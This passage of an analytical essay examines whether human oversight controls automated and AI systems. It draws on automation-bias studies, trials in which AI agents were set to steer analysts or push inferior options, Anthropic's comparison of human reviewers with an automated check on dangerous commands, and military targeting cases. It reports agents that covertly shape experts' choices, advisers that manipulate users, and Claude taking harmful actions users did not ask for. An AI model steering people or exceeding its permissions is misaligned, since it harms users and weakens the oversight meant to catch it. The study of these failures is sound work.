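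The experiments changed both how much control people had and how much they believed they had. To isolate the effect of a mistaken belief, researchers would have to give two groups of officials the same AI system and approval step, but different information about how many errors reviewers usually catch. If the group given the higher figure delegated more, the difference would come from belief alone.

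## What happens when people oversee AI

An approval step protects an organisation only if the reviewer recognises the cases she should refuse. Long before modern AI, engineers had reason to doubt that reviewers could do this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, and operators who no longer run the process lose the skills they would need in an emergency. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors at once, its operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

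In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal stops checking a reliable agent closely because it is no longer worth the effort. In Bainbridge's account, by contrast, an operator may fail despite trying hard. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran some of the first experiments on automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students did a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain events. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it more often than students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many took it even though the gauges, which were always right, contradicted the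 aid. Working with an automated system can therefore lower the share of problems a reviewer catches.

Experience with AI may change how much people rely on it, but more experience doesn't always mean more reliance or less. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that West Point cadets did later. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. An institution whose staff have just learned to use AI might therefore be the most prone to over-reliance. But the study compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how any one person's reliance changes with experience.

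### An agent with a preference

Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, unlike the question of whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the assumption that experts who use an AI agent for such work "still make the decisions that matter". It describes a trial from *Who's Aligned to Whom*, in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members subsidised advice. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much the advice raised productivity, then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

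The analysis involved four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs;
- compare the farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or compare how productivity changed over time;
- cover every member of the cooperative or only the farms that enrolled;
- count each farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

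In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which option the AI agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

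They went with the agent on 86% of the four analytical decisions. Since an agent with no influence would have matched half of their choices by luck, a better measure is how much its preference changed what people chose:

P(option A | agent favours A) − P(option A | agent favours B) = 0.72

This has the same form as ΔP in the button experiments, with the agent's preference in place of the button. If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice either way.

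The agent mostly influenced analysts who had not yet made up their minds. Cornelißen reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

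The final recommendation was less clearly affected. The agent's preference shifted it by 17 points, but chance would produce an effect this large about 7% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant. But a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations using only the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The four preferences, each set by a coin flip, can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three analysts per combination, so the 82% needs confirmation in a larger trial.

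### Whose recommendation was it?

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

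These answers come closer to measuring felt control than anything in the automation-bias experiments, but they do not quite show an illusion of control. The analysts could have chosen the other option at any point, so they were right if they believed they could. Nearly half did not rate the recommendation as more their own. An explanation that leaves out the agent is also weak evidence that the analyst has forgotten its role. An analyst who has to explain why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for using that measure, even if she remembers who suggested it. Participants did recall most of their decisions accurately.

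The report's readers face the more serious problem. A cooperative's board would take the analyst's signature as evidence of her independent judgment, and it could not learn from most of these explanations that an agent had settled much of the analysis. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agent had considerable real authority, while the analyst kept all of the formal authority.

Experts gave unreliable accounts of their own reasoning before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated prices to students and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The listed price influenced both groups' judgments equally. The students admitted this, but most estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

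### Was following the agent a mistake?

Because both options were defensible in every decision, the trial could not measure how many errors the analysts would have caught. Following the agent may have been sensible. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers randomised the agent's preferences but not whether people had an agent, so differences between the two groups may account for some of this improvement. Even so, a manager might reasonably accept an agent's preferences for certain statistical methods if using it meant far fewer serious flaws.

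That argument fails if the agent's preferences are bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some options were worse by design. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers were secretly set up to promote an inferior option, and one of these also used established persuasion techniques. They raised the share of people who preferred the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Yet 87% and 79% of participants called these two advisers helpful in the financial decisions. Those ratings concern the advisers' quality, so they show misplaced trust but not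 whether people felt in control.

The analyst trial has other weaknesses. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration doesn't matter much for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is a reason for extra caution about the borderline results. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had no more than two years' experience in data analysis.

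Being told to take a side may also have made the agent more persuasive than an ordinary one, though ordinary agents have preferences too. Cornelißen reports that without any instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In real use, those preferences would not vary at random between analysts. If ten teams used the same agent and all chose the same method, their agreement would look like independent confirmation even though much of it came from the agent. A second reviewer who consulted the same agent would also be a weaker check, because she would be relying on the same information as the person she was checking.

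It is unclear how much expertise protects people. In the analyst trial, neither research experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and checked the agent's output closely, and finished less as a result. Expertise may help people recognise an invalid solution more than it helps them resist a good argument for one of two valid solutions.

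Skill at a task also doesn't guarantee skill at using an automated aid. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they had computer assistance. Six readers are a very small group, but a hospital that assigned its best readers to supervise such a system would want to know whether the result holds.

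### A dangerous command among routine ones

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these requests for many users with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing this check with human reviewers.

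A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

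People also did worse as requests accumulated. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline. Another possible explanation is that people who approve everything quickly get through more requests, so careless reviewers made up a larger share of those who reached 50.

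Reviewers let through 83% of dangerous commands at the start and 95% later, so even if they had never tired, they would still have missed about five in six.

### Would a person add anything to the automated check?

An organisation could keep its human reviewers and run the automated check as well. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The rest follow by subtraction:

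| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At least one of the two stopped 943 commands, so adding a person raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the check had missed commands independently, the combined rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.890) × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 0.905

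or 90.5%. Independence would also mean that people caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, when in fact they caught six. If each session counts as a separate trial, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

The shortfall of about one percentage point hardly matters compared with the error an organisation would make by assuming that its reviewers are good. Suppose it relies on people alone and assumes that they catch 90% of dangerous commands, when the true rate is 13.6%. Its actual loss, relative to the loss it expected, would be

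(1 − 0.136) ÷ (1 − 0.90) ≈ 8.6

An organisation that expected to lose $5 million a year would lose about $43 million. Using both safeguards would not prevent this kind of mistake. An assessor who correctly rated the automated check at 89.0%, assumed 90% for the reviewer and treated the two as independent would calculate a combined catch rate of 98.9%. Losses would then be about nine and a half times what she expected.

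The 90% figure is an assumption, because Anthropic reports only what the testers did, not how much control they felt they had. Some may have expected to catch nearly everything, while others may have known they were approving things without checking them carefully. The experiment is strong evidence that human oversight can be very weak, but it does not show that the testers had an illusion of control.

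### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many approve them by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure is a good measure of how many dangerous commands people catch. If one request in a thousand were dangerous and reviewers never refused a safe one, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than a reviewer who approved everything without looking.

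The same users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval, so they probably don't just approve whatever appears on the screen. A plan takes some thought, and a bad one can waste an afternoon, whereas a permission request interrupts work that is already under way. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger either. Even a careful review of the plan would not stop a harmful command that appears only when the agent carries out the plan.

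Many users have also turned off approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In all, 62% of users have either used that mode or set Claude Code to run a type of shell command without approval, and such commands can delete files or change a system's settings. These users have given up some control, but they need not overestimate how much they have left, since they made the change themselves. Their employer could well overestimate it if its records list a person as approving every command.

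### How far the result extends beyond the test

The testers had little reason to be careful. They were working in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose, and may have correctly assumed that nothing they approved could do any harm. A developer who could delete her own company's database would probably look more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

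Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and says that business users who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It designed the automated check and published the comparison while announcing that the check would become the default. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and a small bias in the design couldn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%. But an independent team might have chosen different commands or recruited people who were working on their own projects.

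Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

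Anthropic had earlier tested the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions themselves, and others were discovered only afterwards. People therefore catch some dangerous actions, but their share can't be estimated from this sample, which leaves out any that nobody noticed.

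In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. This suggests that users could add to the check by catching such mistakes, since they know what they meant and don't have to infer it. Testers working on an assigned task had much less of this private knowledge, so the experiment may underestimate how much a developer would add on her own project.

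Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves, and calls auto mode a poor substitute for careful human review of them. Its experiment did not measure how many dangerous commands people would catch in such reviews.

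## Military case histories

The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had little to lose, but officers who supervise missiles and attack warnings train for years and know that a mistake can kill people. Armed forces have also relied on automation for decades, and inquiries into some of their worst errors describe minute by minute what the people in charge knew and did.

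The known cases are a biased sample. Most published cases from conventional war are failures, because a navy that shoots down an airliner has to explain why, while an officer who rightly overrules a computer may leave only a line in a log. All recorded false alarms of nuclear attack ended without a launch, but if one had led to nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to investigate it. We therefore can't use either group to estimate what share of errors oversight catches.

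Hindsight also makes these cases hard to judge. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended rated that ending as more likely than did people who didn't know, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. An investigator who knows that a dot on a screen was an airliner can easily conclude that an officer who had four minutes to decide was overconfident. The cases are more useful for showing where a safeguard failed between noticing an error and stopping it than for judging the officer's confidence.

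### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) calls automated air defence the closest earlier parallel to AI targeting, because it can complete an attack without human intervention, though only within limits people set in advance. The American Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and recommends which to shoot down. An operator can require the system to wait for approval or let it fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

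The first friendly aircraft that a Patriot battery shot down in the 2003 Iraq war was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's own radar would have been the obvious target. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal, received none, and fired in self-defence. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide.

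It also found that the crew had very little basis for questioning the software. The classification rules were much too broad for Iraq because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not ask what headquarters saw. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

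The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, shot down on 2 April. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, later analysed both incidents. By his account, operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The officer meant this as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

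This is one of the few cases in which the order itself shows a mistaken belief about control. The people involved thought there was still a decision to make, but humans had already made the last one. The crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, knew they were firing and were wrong only about the target.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot in 2005. It judged the system a success against missiles but criticised both the lack of a shared picture of the airspace and the identification equipment, which had also performed poorly in many exercises. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That might make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

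With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier could raise a high proportion of false alarms. If the software had recognised every enemy missile and mistaken a friendly aircraft for one on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew told that the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that any given alarm was almost certainly real.

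The task force recommended giving operators more control. Hawley thought this would accomplish little unless they also had the expertise to use it. He argued that the Army had treated automation as a reason to field less experienced crews and train them in routine drills. He also said that tracks had already been misclassified in testing. Bainbridge had warned of much the same problem twenty years earlier.

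### The Vincennes: a crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft automatically and displayed their speed, altitude and identification signals. The captain delegated tracking to Aegis but kept the decision to fire, and he relied on his crew to tell him what the displays showed.

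The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could check the crew's accounts against the ship's recordings. Aegis had correctly tracked an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had seemed to pick up a military code, but it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. Once some of the crew believed they faced an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that belief. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

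The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and received no answer. A year earlier, two Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors after its crew failed to defend it, so the captain knew what could happen if he waited. The inquiry found that he had acted reasonably on the information he received.

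People introduced the error in this case, and greater deference to the automated system would have saved the airliner. Requiring a human in the loop would not have helped, because people were already in it. However, Aegis presented its correct data in a form that was easy to misread under fire. The large screens did not show altitude, and to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small separate display.

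In December 2024 the USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class, fired at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the cruiser fired both shots within about a minute, and the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer who noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile.

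Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigation, as quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, found that the officer on watch with the carrier group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved the first jet, since the missiles were already in the air. But the *Gettysburg* had also identified a third Super Hornet as a possible threat, and for those minutes that jet's safety depended on the cruiser's crew holding fire without an order. The carrier group had the information and authority to stop the firing but was slow to use them.

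### False alarms of nuclear attack

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, delegated the detection of missile launches to satellites, radars and computers. Officers had to judge whether a warning was genuine before passing it to the people who could order a response.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the warning against data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. The false warning came from test data that had entered the live warning computers.

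In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused two more alarms within a few days. Messages that should have reported zero missiles reported numbers such as 2 and 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and NORAD's sensors again showed no missiles.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false warnings of attack for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognized that the computers' information was false and prevented any irreversible response. They also reported that in eighteen months, 147 false warnings had been serious enough for officers to assess them as possible attacks, a rate of nearly two a week.

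The best-known false alarm occurred on the Soviet side on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives the common version, in which Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. In interviews decades later, Petrov said he had told them the alarm was false. He thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust. The Soviet investigation remained secret, and the incident became public only in the 1990s.

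### Control, or luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that human control worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan disputes such conclusions in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found that safety measures sometimes created new dangers, and that organisations had strong reasons to present close calls as successes, which made it harder to learn from them. In one of his examples, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A test tape contributed to that false alarm, and test data caused a more serious one in 1979.

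Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that the outcome of some nuclear crises depended on events that nobody controlled, and that governments and scholars later credited good management. Because they leave out luck, they believe such crises are more controllable than they are. Dillon and Tinsley found the same mistake among managers who counted near misses as successes, though the stakes there were far lower.

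A few good outcomes say very little about how strong the control was. If each of the three American alarms in 1979 and 1980 had carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, all three would still have ended well about half the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The 147 lesser warnings are weak evidence of how officers would judge a convincing warning during a crisis, because most were probably easy to dismiss. Their number makes them look like better evidence, since there would have been only about a 5% chance of getting through them all if each had carried a 2% chance of catastrophe.

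One way to separate control from luck is to ask whether the outcome would have been the same with somebody else on duty, or in a different week. By that standard, the American alarms are fairly good evidence of control, because checking a warning against the satellites and radars was normal procedure and any competent crew would have done it. But the timing was lucky. Although relations with Moscow were poor, neither country expected an imminent attack, whereas many people had in October 1962.

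The outcome in Petrov's case depended more on luck. He said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, while he had a civilian education, and that one of them might have reported the alarm as a real attack. He doubted the alarm mainly because the faulty system happened to report only five missiles. He would not have had that reason if it had reported hundreds, as NORAD's computers did in 1979. However, Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the officers above him might have waited for radar confirmation, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a war may be exaggerated.

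Pelopidas's argument also has a weakness, because almost any success looks lucky if one changes enough of the circumstances, and failure can be possible without being likely. A well-designed system should make success depend less on who is on duty, as the independent sensors did in 1979. Such an arrangement is harder to find behind Petrov's decision, yet Keating writes that people who insist on human control of nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

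### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets in Gaza. His account relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers approved its choices after a sample check found it about 90% accurate.

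By this account, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 people on the list in about 206 hours. A 10% error rate across the list would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The reported check would miss nearly all of the men among them, because confirming that a target is male does not distinguish a militant from a wrongly identified man. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the intelligence behind the recommendation.

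The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and military rules. The army has published no inquiry that would settle the disagreement. A list from a database can still determine what an analyst sees first, so whether Lavender is called a database or an AI system matters less than whether analysts made those independent checks.

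Lavender is weaker evidence of an illusion of control than it first appears. Keating repeats *+972*'s description of personnel who served as a "rubber stamp", and one of the officers told Abraham that he added nothing as a human except the approval. If that was true, he judged his own control accurately. Any illusion would have been held by commanders or lawyers further up the chain who counted his approval as a check on the system, and the published accounts contain little about what they believed.

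### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike came about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, the figure given by Iranian state media. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* divides the 182 into 168 children and 14 teachers. The strike was the deadliest reported of the war, according to Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

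The most likely cause is old data. Just Security summarises reports that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces probably responsible and blamed an outdated entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the military's target database. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

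Something very similar happened without AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong address for it. Planners checked the target against databases that still listed the embassy at its former location, so none of the checks revealed the error. One intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

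### What Maven did, and who was expected to check

The role of AI in the Minab strike is harder to establish. US forces planned much of the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and uses Anthropic's Claude model. Senior officials said that the system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Commanders could have spent longer than that on each target, since many people worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets earlier.

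Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. It adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

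A later Bloomberg investigation drew on information from officials involved in the unpublished inquiry and attributed a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan summary of the investigation, lists overreliance on Maven, old intelligence and staff cuts among the causes. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody with that responsibility had reviewed the site.

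The two explanations are compatible. Maven could have made the false entry more dangerous without creating it, because faster planning leaves people less time to find errors in the data. Erfan also relays that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. If both statements are accurate, the staff had an illusion of control, because they were relying on a safeguard that Palantir did not think it had supplied. However, the evidence for what the staff expected is secondhand, and the staff are unnamed.

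Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites CNN as reporting that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but other outlets carried similar reports. If the report is accurate, the commanders went ahead despite a warning, which would suggest haste or a tolerance for risk more than a false belief that someone had checked.

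American procedure also included an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started this step for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both criticisms apply regardless of what software the planners used.

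The official findings remain unpublished. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that the investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings' release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Military Times quotes an earlier group of lawmakers who asked what may be the most important question: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" A yes would not settle the matter, because a person who checked the target against the same database would have found a match.

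The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The changes let Maven re-examine intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the main database. The most promising change is the addition of more public information, because a map or a recent photograph can reveal database errors that rechecking the same entry would miss. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

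### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the warning was false and that American forces had begun to act on it.

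*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an episode that one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

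The analyst had delegated the identification of the cargo to a chatbot. Commanders still decided whether to board the ship, but everyone who acted after the analyst was responding to a false claim. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chatbot briefly had real authority over a military operation in which it had no formal role. The report's standard format gave readers no obvious sign that its central claim came from a chatbot, so officers may have felt that they were exercising their usual judgment over an ordinary report.

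A human check did catch the error, which should count in favour of oversight, but it came late, after several people had presumably read and accepted the report. Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the error was found. If a closer look was required before any boarding, the safeguard worked as designed, though with little time to spare. If it happened only because one official was curious, the next false report might get through. The military has not published an inquiry, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

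Intelligence agencies made the same kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in a conclusion while knowing less about where the data came from.

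More sources of information do not always improve a decision, whether or not AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. He now opposes handing lethal decisions to machines, but says an AI system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

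### Time, independent information and the power to refuse

| Case | Time to decide | Independent information | Power to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Almost none | Yes | 2 killed |
| Patriot and Hornet, 2003 | Very short | Not used in time | Lost once the launchers were ready | 1 killed |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Correct data on the ship's displays | Yes | 290 killed |
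| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Minutes | Direct data from satellites and radars | Yes | No launch |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Ground radar, and his own reasoning | Could call the alarm false | No launch |
| Lavender, as reported | About 20 seconds | Little used | Yes | Disputed |
| Minab, 2026 | Years to correct the data, unknown for the final review | Existed, but not in the target database | Yes | About 150 to 182 killed |
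| Chinese ship, 2026 | Long enough to re-examine the evidence | The original intelligence | Yes | Called off |

Someone had the power to refuse in nearly every case, so that power does little to explain why some cases ended well. The *Vincennes* captain could have held his fire, and American commanders could have removed the school from the target list. Organisations nevertheless mention this power more often than any other feature. The Yeshiva World reports that Pentagon officials, when asked about Minab, stressed that human commanders still decide whether to strike. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

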